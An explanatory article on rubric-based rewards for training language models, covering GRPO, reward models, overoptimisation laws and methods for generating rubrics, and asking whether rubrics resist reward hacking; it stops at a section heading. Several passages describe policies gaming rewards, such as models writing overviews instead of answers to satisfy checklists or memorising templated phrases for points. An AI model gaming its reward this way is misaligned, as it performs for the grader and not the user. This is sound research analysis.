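# Synthetic rubrics for reward modelling, and whether rubric-based grading resists reward hacking

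## What is a rubric reward, and how does it differ from a holistic score?

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading answers to a given prompt, usually weighted by importance. Rubrics come from education, and in recent years AI developers have also used them to train language models. A judge, itself a language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Human experts can write rubrics, but their time is expensive and a training run may need one for each of twenty thousand prompts. Another language model therefore often writes them, and rubrics made this way are called synthetic rubrics.

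The older way to grade an open-ended answer is a holistic score, which is one overall rating or preference without separate criteria. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) name four properties that distinguish a rubric. Its criteria are written in plain language, have an explicit structure, and divide into independent units, and a second evaluator could check each unit and reproduce the verdict. At the finest level of detail, which they call atomic, every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition.

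Researchers want rubrics because some tasks have no answer key. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem or run tests on a piece of code, but there is no similar check for an answer to a question about chest pain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer key as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1 that a program can check.

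### How a reward trains a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For each prompt the policy produces several answers, a scoring procedure attaches a reward to each, and an update to the policy raises the probability of the better-scoring answers. Many rubric studies use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and assigns answer $i$ the advantage

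$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

An answer that scores above the group's mean gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while one that scores below it becomes less likely. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. The *DeepSeekMath* runs sampled 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16.

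Adding the same amount to every reward in the group does not change the advantages, so a criterion that all the answers meet gives no training signal on that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so a tiny gap in a group whose rewards barely differ pushes the policy as hard as a wide gap would in another group, even if the tiny gap comes from a mistake by the judge. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a false sentence in a winning answer becomes more likely along with the rest of it.

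### Three kinds of holistic score

The classic source of reward is a reward model, a model trained to score answers in place of human raters. Its training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. That model assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that only the difference between two scores affects which answer wins:

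$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. To fit the scores, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train the model to minimise $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the pairs. The reward model can then score a single answer without comparing it to another.

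A judge's rating requires no fitting, because the developer prompts an off-the-shelf language model for a mark from 1 to 10 and rescales it to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues used two such ratings as baselines, one from a judge that saw only the prompt and the answer, and one from a judge that also saw a reference answer. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview for practitioners, notes that judge models tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, and may bunch their marks on one part of the scale. Bunching is a problem for GRPO because it learns from differences between the marks, and there are none if all sixteen answers to a prompt get a 7.

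Another method is pairwise preference, where the judge receives two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers in the prompt can affect the judge's choice. GRPO requires one number per answer, so the developer also has to convert the preferences into rewards, for instance by calculating the share of comparisons that each answer wins.

A reward model's score, a 1-to-10 rating and a pairwise verdict can all reflect the standards a good rubric would spell out. But the model weighs accuracy, completeness and tone internally, and even a judge that explains its verdict does not show how much each counted.

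### The rubric reward, worked through

A rubric moves that trade-off into a formula. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it in a general form. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for a desirable property and negative for an undesirable one. The judge's verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the property holds of the answer and 0 if it does not. The reward is

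$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

or, in words, the points for good criteria met plus the points for bad criteria avoided, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. It always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and compression | 5 | yes | yes |
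| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | no | yes |
| Says how long recovery usually takes | 2 | yes | yes |
| Recommends an unsafe dose of painkiller | −4 | no | yes |
| Points out of 14 | | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 |
| Rubric reward | | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Answer A wins although it is less complete. The first three lines are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, and the fourth is an absence criterion, which an answer meets by leaving something out. Without the fourth line, the maximum falls to 10 points, Answer A scores 0.70, and Answer B gets a perfect 1.00 despite its dangerous advice. In a GRPO group of just these two answers, training would then push the model towards B as strongly as it had pushed it towards A. If the fourth line were kept but weighted at −2 instead of −4, B would lose fewer points for the unsafe dose than A loses for omitting the advice about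 doctors, so B would win even though the rubric penalises its error.

It makes little difference whether the formula gives points for avoiding an error or deducts them for committing one. Since $|w|(1-g) = |w| - |w|g$, the two conventions differ by a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and GRPO cancels constants. For the same reason, it is harmless that an empty answer earns 4/14, or 0.29, on this rubric for containing no bad advice. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by phrasing pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". They weight essential criteria at 1.0, pitfalls at 0.9, important criteria at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on, every weight was also positive, although their formula allows negative ones.

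In a hybrid of the two approaches, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, as opposed to the explicit sum above. The developer doesn't have to tune weights, but loses the separate verdicts on each criterion, which are part of what distinguishes a rubric reward from a holistic score.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

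Whatever its source, the reward that training increases is a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly during the run. Reward hacking occurs when this proxy reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Over-optimisation is the pattern this follows over training, in which true quality rises, peaks and then declines while the proxy reward keeps rising.

The historical result, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's (2022) *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, concerns learned reward models. They wanted to measure how answer quality changes as a policy is optimised harder against such a model, but this would have taken far more human labels than they could afford. They therefore used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million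 and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases the gold score rose and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved. The curves that fitted best were

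$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which over-optimisation eats it up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, did no more than stop training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

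Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, selecting hard on the proxy would still raise true quality, although some of the selection would be wasted on noise. For true quality to fall, the proxy needs worse errors, such as ones that become more common in the region the optimiser is moving towards. Similarly, a judge's random mistakes mostly slow training down, but the policy can learn to exploit a mistake the judge makes every time.

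Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Under their law, the attainable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 40%, and a policy that moves further than the data warrant risks over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation even in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues fits it well.

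None of these experiments used a rubric. A rubric reward with an off-the-shelf judge is not fitted to preference pairs, so the curves do not apply to it directly. They do show that a rubric reward would count as resistant to reward hacking if it could rise a long way before an independent measure of quality started to fall.

### Why written criteria might be harder to game

The hope that written standards would improve on raw preferences predates the rubric reward. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers using about ten principles, then trained a preference model on its choices. They did this partly for transparency, since outsiders can learn little about the goals of training from tens of thousands of human labels, even public ones, because nobody can summarise them. Although people could read the principles, the policy's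 reward was still a holistic score.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards applied the rules directly during training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model a great deal of discretion, and that detail can be lost when a reward model learns the rules. They split a safety policy into binary propositions, for example that a refusal contains a short apology or that it uses judgemental language. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. They then added a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary reward model's score, with the weights fitted to synthetic comparisons.

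HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, uses a separate rubric for each prompt instead of one policy for all prompts. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, which award points for good content and deduct points for bad. HealthBench was built to test models, but Gunjal and colleagues used the format for training rewards and had language models write most of the rubrics.

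Rubric rewards may resist reward hacking for three reasons. First, a reward model has to infer what "better" means from examples, so it can learn to reward anything that correlates with the label. Gunjal and colleagues mention answer length, formatting quirks and annotator biases. Explicit criteria prevent some of this, because a judge that follows the rubric faithfully gives no credit for a confident tone or tidy headings unless a criterion asks for them. Second, separate criteria are easier to judge. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when they classify one specific property than when they rate an answer against a long policy. Third, developers can trace changes in the reward to specific criteria. If the reward jumps halfway through a run, they can see which criteria moved, read the answers that earned the points and rewrite the faulty criterion, which they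 can't really do with a single number from a neural network.

These are good reasons, but they mostly support the claim that rubrics make grading more accurate. Wolfe also concludes that detailed rubrics reduce the risk of reward hacking, but he cites evidence that they bring judges closer to human experts on benchmarks, where no policy is being optimised against the judge. We don't yet know how well accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts robustness under training. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, and they found what they call weak evidence for this. A weak judge can also be inaccurate on narrow questions. In tests by Mu and colleagues, accuracy on individual propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

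Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish mistakes by the judge from omissions in the rubric. In the sprained ankle example, Answer B gets all 14 points and scores 1.00 if the judge overlooks the unsafe dose. It also scores 1.00 if the rubric never mentions doses, even though the judge makes no mistake. A better judge would fix only the first problem. To tell the two apart, Mahmoud and colleagues first have a stronger panel of judges regrade the same answers on the same rubric, which reveals the training judge's errors. They then compare strong judges that have the rubric with strong judges that grade without one, which reveals what the rubric leaves out.

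## How does a language model write a rubric for a prompt?

The simplest rubric is a fixed list of criteria used for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried a list of four, which covered whether an answer was correct, complete, concise and useful, but training with it produced a weaker model than training with rubrics written for each prompt. They think the generic criteria missed what particular questions required. But writing a rubric for each prompt by hand is a lot of work. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. A language model can draft a rubric in a single call, and the draft's quality depends a good deal on what the developer gives the model besides the prompt.

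### Showing the generator a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues give the rubric generator the question and a reference answer from the source dataset, which they describe to it as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive. The generator returns 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. Every description has to be self-contained, so that a reader with no expertise could check it without looking anything up. The generator also sorts the criteria into four categories, and the developers later replace its weights with their own:

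| Category | What belongs in it | Generator's weight | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Style and extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes and omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

In one of their medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. GPT-4o turned this into seven criteria. The two essential ones are applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. Without the reference answer, GPT-4o would have had to come up with the 150 mEq figure itself.

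The rubric's single pitfall accounts for 4% of the reward under the generator's weights (1 point out of 23) and 17% under the training weights (0.9 out of 5.3). Neither set of weights enforces the definition of "essential", under which an answer that misses an essential criterion is supposed to be invalid. An answer that recommends 400 mEq but meets every criterion except the dose still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, under explicit aggregation, which uses the weighted sum. Under implicit aggregation, the judge gives a single mark for the whole rubric. It is given the label "Essential" and can lower the mark by any amount, but nothing guarantees that it will.

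The wording of the pitfalls also causes trouble. The generator must begin each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so an answer that matches a pitfall has committed a fault. In the bicarbonate rubric, the fault is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. Because the training weight is positive, an answer earns 0.9 points for leaving the warning out unless the developer first reverses the wording. Gunjal and colleagues state in a footnote that their pitfalls are phrased positively, but this one isn't.

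When the reference answer is short, the generator has to supply more of the rubric's content itself. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (probably a garbling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. OpenAI's o3-mini still wrote seven criteria, most of which it had to base on the question or its own knowledge. One of them, with a weight of 4, rewards an explanation of how "immulcifiers" modify solubility. The procedure has no later step for checking the criteria, so an error in the question or the reference answer can pass into the reward.

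Reference answers seem to improve synthetic rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 35.9% with synthetic rubrics based on reference answers, 32.0% with synthetic rubrics written without them, and 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians. Changing the model that wrote the rubrics made less difference. In a similar test without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best result, 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32.7% for those of the 72-billion-parameter version. Gunjal and colleagues report no error bars, so differences of about a point may be noise.

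The method is cheap where reference answers already exist, because it takes only one call per prompt. The roughly 40,000 rubrics in the two datasets average 7.5 criteria each, close to the minimum the generator was allowed. Where there is no reference answer, someone has to write one or pay for a stronger model to generate it.

Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2% in a separate set of runs. The generator had seen only a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a generator to write useful pitfalls because it has to predict how the model will fail.

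### Showing it answers that fail

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, therefore tried showing the generator some ordinary model output. Their rubrics, which they call checklists, are lists of yes-or-no questions about the answer. An answer is acceptable if and only if it gets a yes on every question.

"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" compares two ways of producing a checklist. In the direct method, the model that writes the checklist sees only the user's instruction. In the candidate-based method, it also reads answers to the instruction from models of varying ability, then lists the ways an answer could fail and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100. For the training data, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters wrote the candidate answers, and the 72-billion-parameter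 version wrote the checklists.

Suppose the instruction is to write a polite letter of under 150 words that declines an invitation. A generator given only this instruction may turn it into a question, such as "Is the letter polite and under 150 words?" If the generator is also given candidate letters, and one of them apologises at length but never declines, it may add "Does the letter clearly decline the invitation?"

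Viswanathan and colleagues tested both methods on InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 instructions with detailed constraints. GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500 without being told which method had produced them, and the researchers rated those for 50 of the easier instructions by hand.

| Property | By hand: direct | By hand: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
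| Natural (items follow from the instruction) | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective (items are easy to verify automatically) | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive (items cover most of what matters) | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic (each item tests one thing) | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Judged the better checklist of the two (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Direct prompting produced slightly more natural checklists, while using candidate answers produced more objective and atomic ones. The researchers and GPT-4o both rated the candidate-based checklists higher overall. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the trends in the two sets of ratings as consistent, but the researchers rated the candidate-based checklists as more comprehensive and GPT-4o rated them as less so. The ratings also differ greatly on atomicity, where the researchers found a gap of 22 points and GPT-4o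 found almost none. The 50 easy instructions may be unusual, or GPT-4o may overlook compound items that people notice.

Compound items are a problem because the judge has to give one verdict on two properties. If the item is "Is the letter polite and under 150 words?", a strict judge says no to a letter that is polite but too long, so the policy gets no credit for politeness. A lenient judge may say yes to the same letter, which gives the policy credit for a length limit it ignored. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such false positives often do more damage in reinforcement learning than false negatives. One likely reason is that a policy can find the answers that trigger a false positive and produce more of them, whereas after a false negative it can still earn the reward with a different good answer. Splitting the item in two leaves the judge less room for either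 mistake.

The first checklists were still open to reward hacking. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same item to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. This item combines several criteria, although the paper argues for atomic items. The episode also points to a limit of the candidate-based method. The candidates came from models that had not yet trained on checklists, so a habit that appears only under such training was unlikely to be among the failures shown to the generator.

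For exact format requirements, such as a mandatory keyword, a model also writes a small program to check the answer, and the training score is the average of the program's score and the judge's. This helps with things that language models do badly, such as counting letters, but the program can still be a poor test of the answer. In one translation example, it gave full marks to a string that mixed bits of Spanish with Chinese characters and stray code, while the judge gave the same string zero.

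Viswanathan and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. Generation took fairly little compute, since it needed only a few answers from small models and some calls to a larger one, and it used no reference answers or human labour. Grading needed much more. The judge scored each item 25 times to reduce noise, which took 92 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Scoring each item five times cut this to 40 hours but lowered quality somewhat. Models trained with the candidate-based checklists did better than those trained with the direct ones on two of three instruction-following benchmarks and about the same on the third.

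Apart from the comparison on InFoBench, nobody checked whether the checklist items were good. One checklist in the paper, for a question about how dyspraxia affects command in the fire service, has items on whether the text is concise and flows logically. Both are subjective criteria of the kind the method is meant to reduce.

### Combining several generators and raising the difficulty

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to produce criteria that remain useful when all the answers are fairly good. A coarse criterion is easy to meet, and it gives no training signal once every answer meets it. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a check on whether the code handles a particular edge case in linear time. Their dataset covers about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat, and the medical and writing prompts average more than 30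 criteria each.

The pipeline has three stages:

1. **Drafting.** A generator receives the prompt, a reference answer and a set of principles, for example that each criterion should test one thing and avoid vague words such as "good". It writes 3 to 25 criteria with weights of up to 10.
2. **Merging.** Different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce drafts, and a model combines them. It merges two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, and keeps the higher weight.
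3. **Difficulty evolution.** A model reads the merged rubric and two answers that scored highly on it. It then writes stricter criteria that the better answer should pass and the other should fail.

One rubric in the dataset is for a patient who has just had a cast removed after ankle surgery and wants to know why the foot turns red when it touches the floor. Suppose the rubric started from the vague criterion "Explains why the foot turns red". Li and colleagues publish the rubric without stage labels, so the stages assigned below are guesses based on the order and wording of the criteria.

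| Stage | What the answer must do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Name circulatory changes after surgery and the effect of gravity on blood flow as the most likely cause | 10 |
| Merging | As well as the above, attribute the redness to pooled blood and to vessels that cannot constrict properly after immobilisation | 10 |
| Difficulty evolution | Use the exact phrase "dependent rubor" and define it | 10 |

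The drafting stage clearly improves the rubric, because a judge with no medical knowledge can now tell whether an answer gives the right explanation. Merging can catch what one generator missed, but the cautious merging rule leaves near-duplicates in. Four of the 30 criteria in this rubric reward some version of the explanation about gravity, and together they are worth 38 of the 228 points.

The criteria from difficulty evolution are the most worrying for reward hacking. The last five in the rubric require two exact medical terms, a disclaimer with prescribed wording, a numbered list with bold headings, and a section titled "What to Expect Next". They are worth 42 points, 18% of the total, and a policy could earn most of those points by memorising a template. An answer gets 10 points for using and defining "dependent rubor" but only 8 for avoiding advice that conflicts with the surgeon's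 instructions or encourages the patient to ignore worsening symptoms.

Other samples have the same problem. In the rubric for a geometry question whose answer is a single number, the criterion for the correct value is worth 10 of 110 points, the same as a criterion for printing the last line in a set format. When a user asked for "a list" of activities, the rubric required exactly seven. This may result from asking a model to separate two excellent answers. Such answers can differ in quality, but the differences that are easiest to turn into yes-or-no questions are often in wording and layout. The instructions for this stage also don't label either answer as better, so the generator has to decide which one is.

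Li and colleagues nevertheless found that each stage improved the trained model. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter base model, with medical rubrics from successively fuller versions of the pipeline. LLMEval-Med is a physician-validated clinical benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model (GPT-5.1), simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
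| With reference answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With merging | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The base model scored 22.8 on HealthBench before training, so the simplest rubrics accounted for 38 of the 43 points gained. Li and colleagues also regenerated the rubrics for the questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. They credit the pipeline, but the generators had also changed from GPT-4o to much newer models. The better generators may explain much of the gain, since a single newer model with a simple prompt was enough to reach 60.9 on RubricHub's own medical questions.

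Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 30,000 answers by GPT-5.1, each the best of six according to the rubric, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. In their main result, the model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, against a reported 67.2 for GPT-5. This is impressive for a model of its size, but narrow. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the same recipe reached 58.5, against 85.7 for GPT-5. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics much like those used in training, so a model that has learned to cover long lists of medical points may do well on it without giving better medical advice than GPT-5.

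Li and colleagues tested negative weights but left them out. Adding penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, and they attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Their rubrics can still reward an answer for avoiding an error, as with the surgeon's instructions, but have no criteria written specifically to catch mistakes.

RubricHub requires the most computation of these methods. Each prompt needs a reference answer, drafts from several frontier models, a merging step and a further call to raise the difficulty. Longer rubrics also take more computation to grade, because the judge checks one criterion at a time. The policy writes eight answers per prompt, so a 30-criterion rubric requires 240 verdicts per prompt, or more than 15,000 for a batch of 64 prompts. Gunjal and colleagues' explicit aggregation requires about 120 verdicts per prompt with 16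 answers. Li and colleagues rejected a 235-billion-parameter judge because it was too slow.

Despite this expense, the quality control is light. Li and colleagues filtered out samples with abnormal lengths or formatting errors, and they compared the verdicts of people and judge models on 940 criteria. Agreement was substantial for judges with at least 30 billion parameters. But this comparison tests whether a judge applies a criterion as a person would. It does not test whether the criterion belongs in the rubric. People and models would agree almost perfectly on whether an answer contains the phrase "dependent rubor", even if a good answer didn't need it. Li and colleagues also take a strong model's average score of only about 0.6 on their rubrics as evidence of room for improvement, but the model may have lost some of the other 0.4 by leaving out phrases and headings that no reader would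 want.

### How generated criteria differ from human ones

*RubricBench* (2026) compares generated rubrics with human ones. Its annotators judged 17.9% of the generated criteria to be of low necessity, against 10.1% of the human criteria. Omissions were a bigger problem. The best generation method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though people had supplied its high-level criteria. In one example, the user gives an impossible instruction to "handle all cases". The human rubric requires the answer to admit that this can't be done. The generated rubric instead checks for things like specific software libraries, so a misleading answer that claims to be complete passes.

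This seems to conflict with the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that synthetic rubrics trained a model about as well as physicians' rubrics did, but both results can hold if the criteria that generators do find are enough to raise average scores. A policy under stronger optimisation has more opportunity to exploit the criteria that generators miss.

One remedy is to show the generator more human work. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) retrieves existing rubrics for related prompts and uses them as examples. Another remedy is to revise the drafts. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that selects among drafts, fills gaps and removes misleading criteria without human labels, but it still calls the results "far from perfect" and recommends that experts always review them. Reviewing a draft takes much less time than writing a rubric, but doing so for 110,000 prompts would bring back much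 of the expert work that synthetic rubrics were meant to avoid.

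## How are rubrics derived from preference data?

Checking a rubric against preference data is cheaper than expert review. If a dataset already records which of two answers is better, a developer can have a judge compare the answers using the rubric, and discard the rubric if the judge picks the wrong one. A language model can also use the pair to write the rubric, because whatever makes one answer better is a possible criterion. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs for both purposes, then trains a small rubric generator and a small judge on the results, so that grading answers to a new prompt requires neither a reference answer nor a commercial model.

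### Writing criteria from a better and a worse answer

The preference pairs come from public datasets covering general chat, instruction following, science and medicine, and the criterion for the better answer depends on the dataset. UltraFeedback, a general dataset, includes a score for every answer, so Liu and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. In the instruction-following dataset, where programs can check the answers, the better answer passes every check and the worse one fails at least one. For the science and medical datasets, MegaScience and Medical-o1, they generated new answers with open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, ranked them with two existing reward models, Athene-RM-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2, and paired the best with the worst.

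GPT-4.1-Mini then receives the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes the rubric in three steps. Liu and colleagues call this procedure contrastive rubric generation. The model first lists the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a format, as "hard rules". Next it notes specific reasons why the preferred answer is better. Finally it turns each reason into a general criterion, called a "principle". The instructions rule out criteria that mention particular names, numbers or facts, so an observation such as "the chosen answer correctly said that Zeus is a myth" may appear in the second step but not in the rubric. When a dataset ranks more than two answers, the model receives the whole ranking.

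Because the principles can't include specifics, they lack one of the main strengths of rubrics based on reference answers. In the sodium bicarbonate example, the rubric specified a dose of about 150 mEq. A principle could only require an accurate dose, and the judge would have to know what that was.

### Keeping rubrics that reproduce the label

To filter the rubrics, Liu and colleagues have a judge compare the same answers again with the rubric in front of it. A prompt with $m$ ranked answers yields $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and the rubric passes if

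$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly}}{m(m-1)/2} \geq 0.5.$$

They then drop any pair that the judge got wrong, even if the rubric passed overall. With four answers there are six pairs, so a rubric that leads to three correct verdicts passes and contributes those three pairs to the training data. The 0.5 threshold is lenient here, since random guessing would get half the pairs right on average. With two answers there is only one pair, so Acc is either 0 or 1, and the rubric passes only if the judge's verdict is correct.

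One of the paper's case studies illustrates the process. Liu and colleagues used this example from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, to test their finished system, but a training pair would go through the same steps. The prompt asks for a vivid and unique character in fewer than two paragraphs. Answer A, labelled as the preferred answer, is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with piercing eyes. Answer B starts with a fierce young woman, breaks off into what looks like an exam question about characters, and runs well past the limit.

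The rubric has three hard rules: describe a vivid and unique character, use strong imagery and creative language, and stay under two paragraphs. Its five principles call for sensory language, original expression, consistent tone, focus, and no unnecessary elaboration. The judge first chooses a "gatekeeper", the most important criterion that it can check objectively, and picks the paragraph limit. Answer B fails this, so A wins. The verdict matches the label, so the training pipeline would keep both the rubric and the pair. It would discard both if the label had favoured B.

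Two judges that work without such a rubric, RRM-7B and JudgeLRM-7B, preferred B because it was more detailed or more vivid. Liu and colleagues conclude that rubrics help stop judges from favouring overlong answers. The example shows how a hard rule can do this when the user has set a length limit. Most prompts don't set one, so the judge has to rely on a principle like "avoid unnecessary elaboration", which is much easier to interpret loosely.

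The filter also checks only the verdict, so a rubric can pass even if the judge ignores it. The paper lists Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge for this stage. Without a rubric, that model was right on 64.9% of the pairs in Liu and colleagues' own benchmarks, so an empty rubric would pass about two thirds of the time on training pairs of similar difficulty. The filter should catch many rubrics that mislead the judge, but it is poor at removing useless ones. A follow-up, *CDRRM* (2026), tries to cut redundant criteria by having a model profile each answer before it drafts the rubric, but uses the same kind of filter afterwards.

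### Rubric-RM

Liu and colleagues fine-tune two copies of Qwen-3-8B on the surviving data and call the pair Rubric-RM. One copy, the rubric generator, learns to write the rubric from the prompt alone, although the model that wrote the original rubrics had also seen the answers. The other, the judge, learns to produce the reasoning and the verdict from the prompt, the rubric and two answers. Both learn by predicting each next word of the training examples.

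Rubric-RM puts a rubric in the judge's prompt and outputs a pairwise preference, either "A is better" or "B is better". The judge decides how to trade off the criteria rather than computing a weighted share of those met. Much of the transparency remains because the judge has to comment on every criterion, but a developer cannot adjust the weights.

The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks in which a model picks the better of two answers. RM-R1 is a family of reward models that reason in text before choosing. In the last column, the judge gives five verdicts and the majority verdict counts.

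| Model | One verdict | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, untuned, with its own rubrics | 57.7 | |
| RM-R1-7B | 61.7 | |
| Rubric-RM-4B | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| RM-R1-14B | 71.7 | |

The paper's headline claim is that Rubric-RM beats strong models of its size by 8.4%, but this is a gap of 8.4 percentage points (70.1 against 61.7). The first version of *OpenRubrics*, from October 2025, reported 6.8. The untuned model's low score suggests that asking for a rubric isn't enough, and that most of the benefit comes from fine-tuning. It's harder to tell how much of that benefit is due to the rubrics, because RM-R1-7B is built on an older base model. A fairer comparison would be with Qwen-3-8B fine-tuned on the same pairs without rubrics. Also, half of the ten benchmarks test instruction following, where there are explicit rules to check.

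Rubrics written by GPT-4.1-Mini also raised the average score of a commercial judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from 64.9 to 71.3. Its score on a test of precise instruction following rose from 13.2 to 42.5, but its accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs fell from 89.6 to 79.6. The judge was already getting most of these pairs right from an overall impression, and the criteria may have led it to give weight to things that mattered less.

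### Training a policy on the verdicts

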